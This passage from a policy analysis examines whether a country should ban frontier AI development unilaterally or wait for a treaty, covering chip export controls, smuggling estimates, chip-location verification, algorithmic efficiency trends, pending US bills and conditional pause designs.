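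Large numbers of chips are also easier to find than researchers. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to be quite difficult below 100.

### What the MIRI draft would allow

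Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, a technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center. Any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The rules for sales depend on the buyer and the product:

| Buyer | AI chips | Equipment for making AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Approved by default | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus |
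| Non-party | Refused by default | Refused by default |

The Executive Council would at first consist of the US and China, so either could block a sale of equipment to a third member.

Scher and colleagues treat chip-making equipment more strictly than chips because its effects last longer. A chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. A country that bought machines able to make 100,000 chips a year could have a million after ten years. Scher and colleagues especially worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with other members' machines, and then withdraws. Their draft would require a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines during a 12-month notice period. But they also mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

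The article also restricts sales of advanced chips to non-parties, even chips that have nothing to do with AI. Depending on how an annex defined "advanced", this could affect phones and laptops. The restriction would put strong pressure on countries to join, but would also give non-parties a reason to develop their own chip industries.

Article VI would apply only once the treaty was in force. Until then, a country with a ban would rely on its own export laws and any agreements with its allies. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War. The committee operated informally, without a treaty, so a few chip-producing countries could set up something similar before this treaty takes effect.

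### Tracking chips instead of refusing to sell them

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would compare the declared inventory with the chips on site, and cameras would show whether they stayed there. Officials would also confirm that chips reported as broken by their owners had been destroyed.

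The chip controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose are mostly a tracking system, aimed at terrorist groups and small "pariah states". France or the UAE could keep buying chips if their paperwork was in order. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. A country with a ban could adopt the proposed licensing and inspections quickly, since export offices already do similar work, but it would have to add a rule that refuses sales to countries without a ban.

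Aguirre's plan would control chips with a remote "governor" instead of restricting who can buy them. Exporters could then sell chips almost anywhere, which would cost them less than refusing sales, but chips already in use lack a robust governor. A licence requirement for developers, such as the one in *A Narrow Path*, does not restrict chips in countries that haven't adopted it, so a country that relied on licences would also need export controls.

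### How many chips got through to China

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also required licences for Nvidia's weaker H20 chip. By then, China had imported H20s with the combined computing power of around 220,000 H100s. The US dropped the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

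Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be a third of China's computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI based one estimate on indictments and news investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It based another on reports about the resale market inside China. The two estimates, about 530,000 and 700,000, roughly agree.

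The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the assumption that journalists and officials notice about a quarter of the smuggling, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. If the total were 1.6 million, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

Other estimates overlap with this one. Epoch AI cites an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 offers of restricted chips in a partial search of Chinese online marketplaces. These offers implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s.

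Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at about $18,000 each, the value implied by the largest smuggling case. This conversion is rough because not every server contains AI chips.

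In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed many of them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges only that servers worth $510 million arrived there, and the charges remain unproven. In a smaller case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s from Hao Global reached China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* only expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible count of the total.

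Together, the smuggled chips could complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 22 days at the speed assumed for the foreign data centers, but they are scattered among many buyers. China is an unusually hard case for export controls because it has rich technology companies and reselling restricted chips is legal there. Most non-parties would have fewer buyers and less money. But if controls applied to every non-party, officials would have to check sales to dozens of countries that they now pay little attention to.

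Stricter rules also increased the incentive to smuggle. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, when the H20 was unavailable.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would tighten the American controls. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, the Chip Security Act would crack down on smuggling, and the Match Act would force allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration has given feedback on the bills but has not endorsed them.

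*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported in early December that congressional leaders and the relevant committee heads had agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would now block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell series to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An earlier version would have given lawmakers 30 days to stop a licence by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The newer version is a much firmer limit because the president can veto such a resolution.

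The Match Act matters most for the long run because it concerns chipmaking equipment. US officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose the controls on foreign companies if the talks failed. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands has something to lose. Lawmakers have already softened one provision so that equipment makers could still service the restricted machines that Chinese factories own, with US permission. Without servicing, those machines would gradually become unreliable, so whether the US permits it could matter almost as much as the ban on new sales.

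All three bills target China and a few other adversaries. A country that wanted to protect a ban on frontier development would also have to refuse chips to Malaysia, the UAE and perhaps France, which no bill now moving through Congress does.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: data center inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

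The third option locates a chip by timing a signal. A computer at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip can appear farther away than it is by delaying its answer, but it can't answer faster than the signal travels. With several such computers, Hendrycks and colleagues expect to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

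In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the US must adopt software that can report where its processors are for US government audits. This makes the claim that tracking is infeasible much harder to believe.

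The bill's wording leaves room for weak enforcement. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method, including "periodic" inspection. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that inspections need to be random or at short notice, because a data center that knows the date can prepare. The requirement would also apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not affect chips that stay where they are.

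Scher and colleagues doubt that software controls added to existing chips could withstand a determined government. Owners could refuse to install them, and the chips' security is probably too weak to keep out a state's experts. They cite an estimate that robust controls built into the hardware would take two to five years to develop, although less secure ones might be ready within months. Smugglers without government backing would be easier to catch.

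A country with a ban also needs to know more than a chip's location. A chip that correctly reports its location in a legal data center in Johor could still be training a prohibited model. If non-parties receive chips, the exporting country needs some control over how the chips are used, such as Aguirre's governor or the periodic authorisations that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. These controls could also let it shut down chips it has already sold.

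### Chips that are already abroad

MIRI's team expects non-parties' chips to dwindle as they break down and become obsolete. This would probably take longer than that suggests, because most of the chips are new. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold more than a year ago make up 40 percent of the total computing power sold, and those sold more than two years ago make up 16 percent.

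The table shows the share of today's computing power that would remain, assuming that the chips abroad have this age mix, no new ones arrive, and every chip fails at the same age.

| Years after deliveries stop | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 94% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The longer lifetime is more realistic for a country that can't buy replacements. Data centers often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job with less electricity, but an owner who can't get newer chips would keep the old ones running. With a five-year life, about 3 million of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the US and China would still work three years after deliveries stopped. Export controls would stop these countries' total computing power from growing but would do little to reduce it until the fourth year.

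In an ordinary race, a stock of chips that doesn't grow quickly becomes insignificant. A developer with 100,000 chips falls behind rivals who each year add two and a half times as much computing power as the year before. Under a ban those rivals have stopped training, so the old chips remain just as useful for catching up. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that, under their treaty, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world total.

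### Chips that China makes itself

MIRI's team considers it virtually impossible for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI chips if the coalition includes the US, China and their close allies. The situation is very different if China stays outside, because it has its own chip industry.

No reliable public count exists of Huawei's AI chip output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each chip has roughly 80 percent of an H100's rated speed, so these figures amount to about 160,000 and 480,000 H100-equivalents. Output in 2026 may be lower than planned because China is short of high-bandwidth memory, which the US has restricted since December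 2024.

This is little compared with what American companies can buy. Epoch AI estimates shipments by Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But it would be plenty for one large training run. At the speed assumed for the foreign data centers, 480,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, and 160,000 could do it in three months. Chinese developers would need most of these chips to run experiments and serve customers, but a government that thought ASI was within reach could suspend those uses.

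In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. Controls on equipment make large-scale production of Chinese chips more expensive, and the software for those chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost if they had to.

Equipment controls have held up better than chip controls. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to deliver its most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. These machines are the size of a bus and need constant support from the manufacturer, so they are much harder to divert than chips. Chinese factories use older machines instead. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine and that the government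 wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese factories would probably still depend on the older machines if the interim lasted only a year or two, but they might not if it lasted five.

### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Export controls limit how many chips a country can get, but developers also find ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a figure Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, if a model needs 10,000 chips today, an equally capable one could be trained in the same time with about 3,300 chips after one year, 1,100 after two, and 370 after three.

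A cluster of 10,000 chips costs about $310 million and is probably visible to intelligence services. A cluster of 370 chips costs less than $12 million and could fit in an ordinary building. An export control that worked well at the start of the interim would need to be about 27 times as strict three years later to have the same effect.

Ho and colleagues found that the requirement halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows what each rate would mean for the cluster of 10,000 chips.

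| Years | Halves every 14 months | Falls threefold a year | Halves every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 3,300 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 1,100 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,700 | 370 | 70 |

Newer research suggests that small clusters benefit less from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, repeated some past advances in small experiments and found much less improvement than the historical rate implied. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer design, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If small models keep improving this slowly, a group with 370 chips would lag well behind the threefold trend.

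The trend may also slow once a ban stops the leading companies, but even the slowest rate in the table would more than make up for the ageing of chips. After three years, non-parties would have 84 percent of their computing power left, and each chip would accomplish almost six times as much.

MIRI proposes banning research into better algorithms and lowering the limits when necessary. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² within three years to stop the same models. The 16 H100s that the draft allows outside monitored facilities could complete a run of that size in about four weeks. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they don't think governments should monitor those. Export controls can delay this, but they can't prevent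 it if the research continues elsewhere.

### Selling chips and denying them

MIRI proposes refusing chips to non-parties by default, but the United States has loosened its controls on sales to China. On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). An exporter must certify that it ships less than half as much total computing power to China as to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States.

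The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. CNAS estimated that the 50 percent limit would allow about 900,000 H200s, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled through 2025, and the H200s would have almost half as much computing power as China had in May 2026. If China had bought that many, legal sales would have weakened the controls more than smuggling did.

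China apparently bought far fewer. Mayer Brown mentions reports from January that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s and that officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

The US promotes exports to other countries more actively. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support sales of complete American AI packages abroad, including chips, and the government later approved the large purchases by Humain and G42. Supporters of exports, including Nvidia, argue that foreign developers who use American chips will depend on American suppliers, while those who can't get them will turn to Huawei. This argument has some merit for a ban as well, since the US can only cut off customers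 it has. But the cutoff would work slowly, because chips already delivered could run for years. Every shipment before a ban also adds to the chips that non-parties could use during the interim.

Controls that depend on the president can change quickly. The US blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and allowed H200 sales half a year later. A limit written into law, like the one in the AI Overwatch Act, would be harder to reverse. Some of the January rule's conditions would also work badly under a ban. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay deliveries to American customers or use factory capacity that those customers need. A ban that cut American demand for chips would make both conditions easier to meet, just when exporting the surplus chips could most help foreign developers catch up.

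## Should a country ban first, or only when others do?

Export controls on chips and laws that still apply to developers who move abroad would reduce leakage but not end it. A government that wants to stop frontier development must therefore choose between banning it now, despite the remaining leakage, and waiting until its rivals agree to stop too.

### The case against going first

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a pause on large training runs in the West that left companies free to develop better chips. He thought its effect on the risk of a global catastrophe was ambiguous, because it could drive development into laxer jurisdictions and developers would have more hardware to help them catch up afterwards. He expected a pause in the US alone to slow AI materially, but left open whether faster progress later would make up 10, 50 or 90 percent of the delay. He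 also thought a year of pause in 2023 was worth much less than a year of pause later, an argument that has become weaker as models have become more capable.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues against a pause that only some countries adopt. She predicts that illegal projects in the pausing countries would train on hardware abroad, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would join foreign companies, some of them remotely. Other governments would promote AI investment to get ahead during the pause. The pause would therefore stop developers who obey the law, while those who care less about safety continued.

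Belrose also worries that as other countries caught up, pressure to resume would grow, and a government in a hurry might lift the pause all at once. Companies would then have much better hardware than when they stopped, so their models could improve abruptly. At the rate she cites, the chip performance that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it would grow 16-fold over ten years but only by about a third over one year. After a short pause, the extra chips companies had accumulated would matter more than this improvement.

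Companies make a simpler argument for waiting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that a single company could pause more easily than a group, but said this would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that the company would slow down or pause only if other leading developers did so verifiably. This argument is stronger for a company than for a country, because Anthropic's closest rivals are other American companies, and a national ban would stop them on the same day. Anthropic objects to a purely American halt because of China. In a 2026 paper on competition with China, it writes that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

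Officials and AI companies have used the same reasoning against rules much milder than a ban. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the US by 2030. AI companies would lose business under a ban, so their statements are weak evidence of its effects.

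Belrose's prediction is more careful than these slogans. She assumes that AI would keep improving in the other countries at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace". If so, the break-even calculation implies that a ban would delay ASI by more than the length of the lead. Her objection then depends on whether the developers who reached ASI would be more reckless than the ones who had stopped.

Some of her predictions also fit together badly, as one commenter pointed out at the time. She expects governments to leave hardware out of the pause, which suggests they don't consider AI exceptionally dangerous, but she also expects them to be tempted to go to war over foreign AI projects. A government ready to bomb a data center would surely first have tried to cut off its chips and pressure the host country.

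### The case for going first

Another commenter asked Christiano which laxer jurisdictions he had in mind, given that Silicon Valley was close to the most permissive place on Earth for technology companies. Christiano replied that after a Western pause, any country that had not paused would be much laxer. He also thought the US, the EU and the UK were the closest to having rules that reduce catastrophic risk.

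His reply is correct by definition but doesn't show whether the work would become more dangerous by moving. That depends on how careful American developers were before the ban. The US has no licensing requirement for frontier models. China has required companies to register public chatbots since 2023, although the checks are mostly about political content. If neither country does much to prevent a catastrophe, moving a project from one to the other changes the danger little, and a ban that stops most of the work still reduces it.

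Abiri argues that a country doesn't give up a lasting advantage by showing restraint. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules for speed gets only a temporary lead. But he is defending regulation, and his figure gives less support to a ban, because if rivals are that close, the US has little to lose by stopping but somebody else will quickly take over the frontier.

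Supporters also hope that a national ban would make other governments take a treaty seriously. Soares and Yudkowsky argue on their book's website that leaders who understood the danger would want to join an international ban because they would fear for their own lives. Leaders who stayed out would be those who thought, for example, that ASI had a 95 percent chance of bringing them wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. An American ban might change such an estimate more than a speech would, because the US would be giving up something valuable.

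Nuclear testing shows that stopping first can fail or succeed in getting other countries to stop. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped its tests and invited the US to do the same. The US carried on, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. When the Soviet Union stopped again in October 1991, the US Congress voted for a moratorium within a year, and in 1996 governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Cold War had ended between the two attempts, which probably explains the different response better than anything about the Soviet moratoriums themselves.

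When a reader called a national pause a stop-gap, Belrose replied in the comments on her essay that calling it one doesn't mean a global pause will follow. She asked whether a stop-gap that led nowhere would be worse than no pause at all. In the worst case calculated earlier, with foreign developers moving 1.5 times as fast as the frontier did before, an American ban would bring the danger four months closer. If a treaty would delay ASI by ten years, a ban would need to raise the chance of a treaty by a little over three percentage points to make up for those four months. But a ban could also lower that chance, because a Chinese government in first place might be less willing to negotiate than it was in second.

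Part of the dispute comes from confusing a joint pause with a unilateral one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined conversation on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the US and China agree in advance on what would start and end a joint pause, but the opponent keeps answering as if the US would stop alone. The opponent would have a point about the bills in Congress and the British Parliament, since each would bind one country immediately.

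### ControlAI's line between ASI and data centers

Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI think it is good for a country to ban ASI without waiting for others, but they would restrict its precursors, such as computing power and today's AI systems, through international agreements. In their view ASI is uncontrollable, so a country that gives it up loses nothing. The precursors are useful in war, science and business, so they oppose an American ban on new data centers, which they call unilateral disarmament.

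Leahy and Alfour also doubt that a data-center ban would stop ASI, because companies could keep using their existing data centers and spend more on algorithms. They cite the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that training GPT-2, an early language model, originally cost perhaps $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73.

The distinction is sound on costs, but it does less to solve leakage. A company barred from building ASI in the US could improve its algorithms or move to the United Arab Emirates, just like a company barred from building a data center. A ban on ASI alone is also difficult to enforce, because prosecutors need something they can measure before a training run, such as FLOP or chips, which are precursors to ASI.

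ControlAI's own proposals, the British bill and *A Narrow Path*, both provide for limits on precursors, such as licences for large models. Licensing a precursor is milder than prohibiting it, so the proposals don't contradict Leahy and Alfour outright. But if regulators refused every licence for a frontier model, that would amount to a prohibition. A ban on ASI without limits on precursors would stop little of today's work and so push little of it abroad. Adding those limits would make the ban effective, but would also give companies a reason to leave.

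### Export bans on countries without similar safeguards

A country that bans first can refuse to export chips to countries that don't follow. In March 2026, half a year before his bill to ban ASI, Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the US until Congress passed laws on several subjects. The Commerce Secretary would also have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to the ones that would end the moratorium. The ban would also cover shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country.

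The House version, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June with nine cosponsors, has a similar clause. According to her office's summary, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the ban applies to countries without equivalent safety and environmental laws.

The Senate text requires more than that. The required laws include federal approval of AI products before their release, measures against job losses, a share of AI companies' wealth for the public, a local veto over data centers, and union jobs in those built after the moratorium. A country that prohibited all frontier training could fail this test because it let data centers hire non-union workers, while one that kept approving frontier models might pass if it had strict labour and environmental laws. To reduce leakage, the condition should be a comparable limit on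 training.

The bill doesn't define "comparable" or set up a procedure for deciding it, so the decision would in practice fall to the Commerce Secretary. The US would fail the test on the day of enactment, because the purpose of the moratorium is to make Congress write the missing laws. Few countries, if any, would pass. The export ban also has no end date, so it would remain in force after the moratorium ended.

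The clause is a better barrier to leakage than its condition. It would keep chips that American companies could no longer install at home from going to new foreign data centers, which largely answers Leahy and Alfour's warning about construction in the UAE. It would not stop anyone from renting chips that are already abroad, such as those in Johor. It also seems not to cover the machines that make chips, since those aren't used in data centers. American chip companies would lose most of their AI customers at home and abroad at once, so they would lobby hard for exceptions.

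An export ban is a believable threat because a government that fears ASI makes itself safer by withholding chips, even if its exporters lose money. But the bill offers other countries no matching promise, because the American moratorium would continue whatever they did. Its findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, although both said they would support one if other countries slowed down too.

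When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that advocates of such a moratorium misjudge the politics even if they are right about the risks.

### A pause that the government can lift

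Under Aguirre's plan, the US may resume its largest training runs if other countries don't take similar steps, which gives them a different reason to follow.

Suppose a rival would most like to continue alone, would accept a joint halt as second best, and likes a race least. If the US pauses unconditionally, the rival continues alone. If the rival is sure that the US would resume in response, it can only choose between a joint halt and a race, so it stops. If the three outcomes are worth, for illustration, 10, 6 and 2 to the rival, it stops when it thinks the chance of the US resuming is more than 50 percent. A clause that lets the US resume has no effect on a rival that prefers a race to a joint halt.

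If a government paused because it thought ASI could kill everyone, resuming would increase that danger, so its rivals may conclude that its threat to resume is a bluff. If it convinces them that it would resume, it also suggests that it doesn't think the danger is so great, which makes its pause a weaker argument for a treaty. Aguirre's version has less of this problem than a ban on ASI would, because the US would only be threatening to resume training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The threat also weakens with time, because resuming would no longer put the US ahead once a rival had caught up, which could take six months to a year. To be useful, the clause needs a deadline well before then.

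In 1992, Congress included a conditional clause in its moratorium on nuclear tests. The law allowed a few more tests and then prohibited them after September 1996, unless a foreign state tested a weapon after that date. India and Pakistan did so in May 1998. The US was then legally free to resume testing but did not. A conditional clause therefore permits a government to resume, but rivals still have to guess whether it would.

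The nuclear clause had a clear trigger, since seismographs around the world record underground explosions. In the *Appendixes*, Aguirre doesn't say what would count as similar steps or how anyone would check them, so the US executive branch would decide. A president who disliked the pause could announce at any time that China had not done enough. Congress could make that harder by listing the steps, such as a legal limit on training runs and access for inspectors, and by requiring a public finding before the pause ended. In Aguirre's tables of safety standards, models above 10²⁷ FLOP remain prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap. That rule would take the decision away from any single government, but it would also remove the threat to end the pause if China didn't act.

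### Waiting for enough members

For precursors, Leahy and Alfour instead propose an agreement that takes effect only when a critical mass of states has joined. No country would then have to trust the others to follow, and there would be less leakage because the largest developers would stop together. They don't say how many states would be enough.

Older treaties show how long the wait can be:

| Treaty | Members needed for it to take effect | Time after signing began |
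|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | 11, with two thirds of world consumption of the restricted chemicals | 15 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | US, UK, Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 65 | 4 years |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | 55, with 55 percent of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 7 years |
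| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

These times leave out the negotiations before signing. If ASI were 24 months away, only the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have taken effect in time. If an American ban gained six more months, the other three would still have been too late. The extra time would matter more for a treaty that governments are close to finishing.

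The threshold also determines who can block the agreement. If it were 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, the US and enough of its allies could reach it without China, and the agreement would bind them while their main rival carried on. China's share is about 10 percent, so its membership would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90 percent. Naming the US and China as required members would be simpler, but would give each of them a veto, as the test-ban treaty gave to 44 states.

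While countries wait for one another, the work a ban would stop remains legal everywhere. Companies that expect the threshold to be met soon also have a reason to finish their largest training runs first. Governments can shorten the wait by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization succeeded it in 1995. The US and China could likewise stop when they signed and let other countries join later. They are at an early stage, however. Before the two governments met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development but expected no treaty from the meeting.

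### Letting safety institutes decide

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose condition is a level of risk. Developers above a FLOP threshold would have to let government bodies such as AISI test their models at intervals during development. If the testers found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member state would have to make sure its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it needs both the US and China to be effective.

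States might accept this sooner than a ban, because it would prohibit nothing, and so leave no pause to escape, until the testers objected. But once testers stopped one model, a rival company in another member state could carry on with a model that had passed and hire the engineers from the stopped project.

Governments might also be judging their own companies' models. Scholefield and colleagues report that, because of security clearances, institutes may be able to run the tests that need the deepest access only on models developed in their own country. Members would therefore have to recognise one another's results. China has no official national institute, although researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. If one country's testers were more lenient than others, developers would have a reason to move there, and the treaty would create a new form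 of regulatory arbitrage among its members. Joint testing teams would reduce the problem, but they would still rely on tests that, as AISI says, cannot certify that a system is safe.

### Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out

Countries that could host displaced work may want something in return for refusing it. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They describe a proposal by Trager and colleagues in which an international organisation would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. These restrictions would matter to a country that exports AI services, but not to a government that wanted ASI for its army.

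The Montreal Protocol used both kinds of incentive. Members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and from the early 1990s a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But the substitutes were good, so the countries that joined gave up little.

Paying a country to turn away a single training run might be cheap, because most of the $870 million that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost goes to the owner of the chips. At the Johor site's rate of power consumption, 100,000 H100s would use about 280 million kilowatt-hours over the 145 days, which would cost $28 million at ten cents each. The host government would get only part of that, along with some tax. Malaysia would want far more to give up its whole data center industry, but it could keep the data centers and forbid runs above a limit, provided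 that inspectors could check. Aguirre's plan offers members technical support in managing their AI systems, which might include help with those checks.

If the reward were chips, a country could keep them after withdrawing from the treaty. Scher and colleagues see the same danger in sales of chip-making equipment. Access to chips in other members' data centers would be safer, because those members could cut it off.

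For countries that refuse, Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls, sanctions, tariffs and trade embargoes, and say that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues ASI. Soares and Yudkowsky would also allow military force as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. They envision a coalition of major powers that all believe their survival is at stake. Before a treaty, the US might be making these threats alone. It could probably pressure Malaysia or Norway into refusing a training run, but threatening China with force would risk nuclear war.
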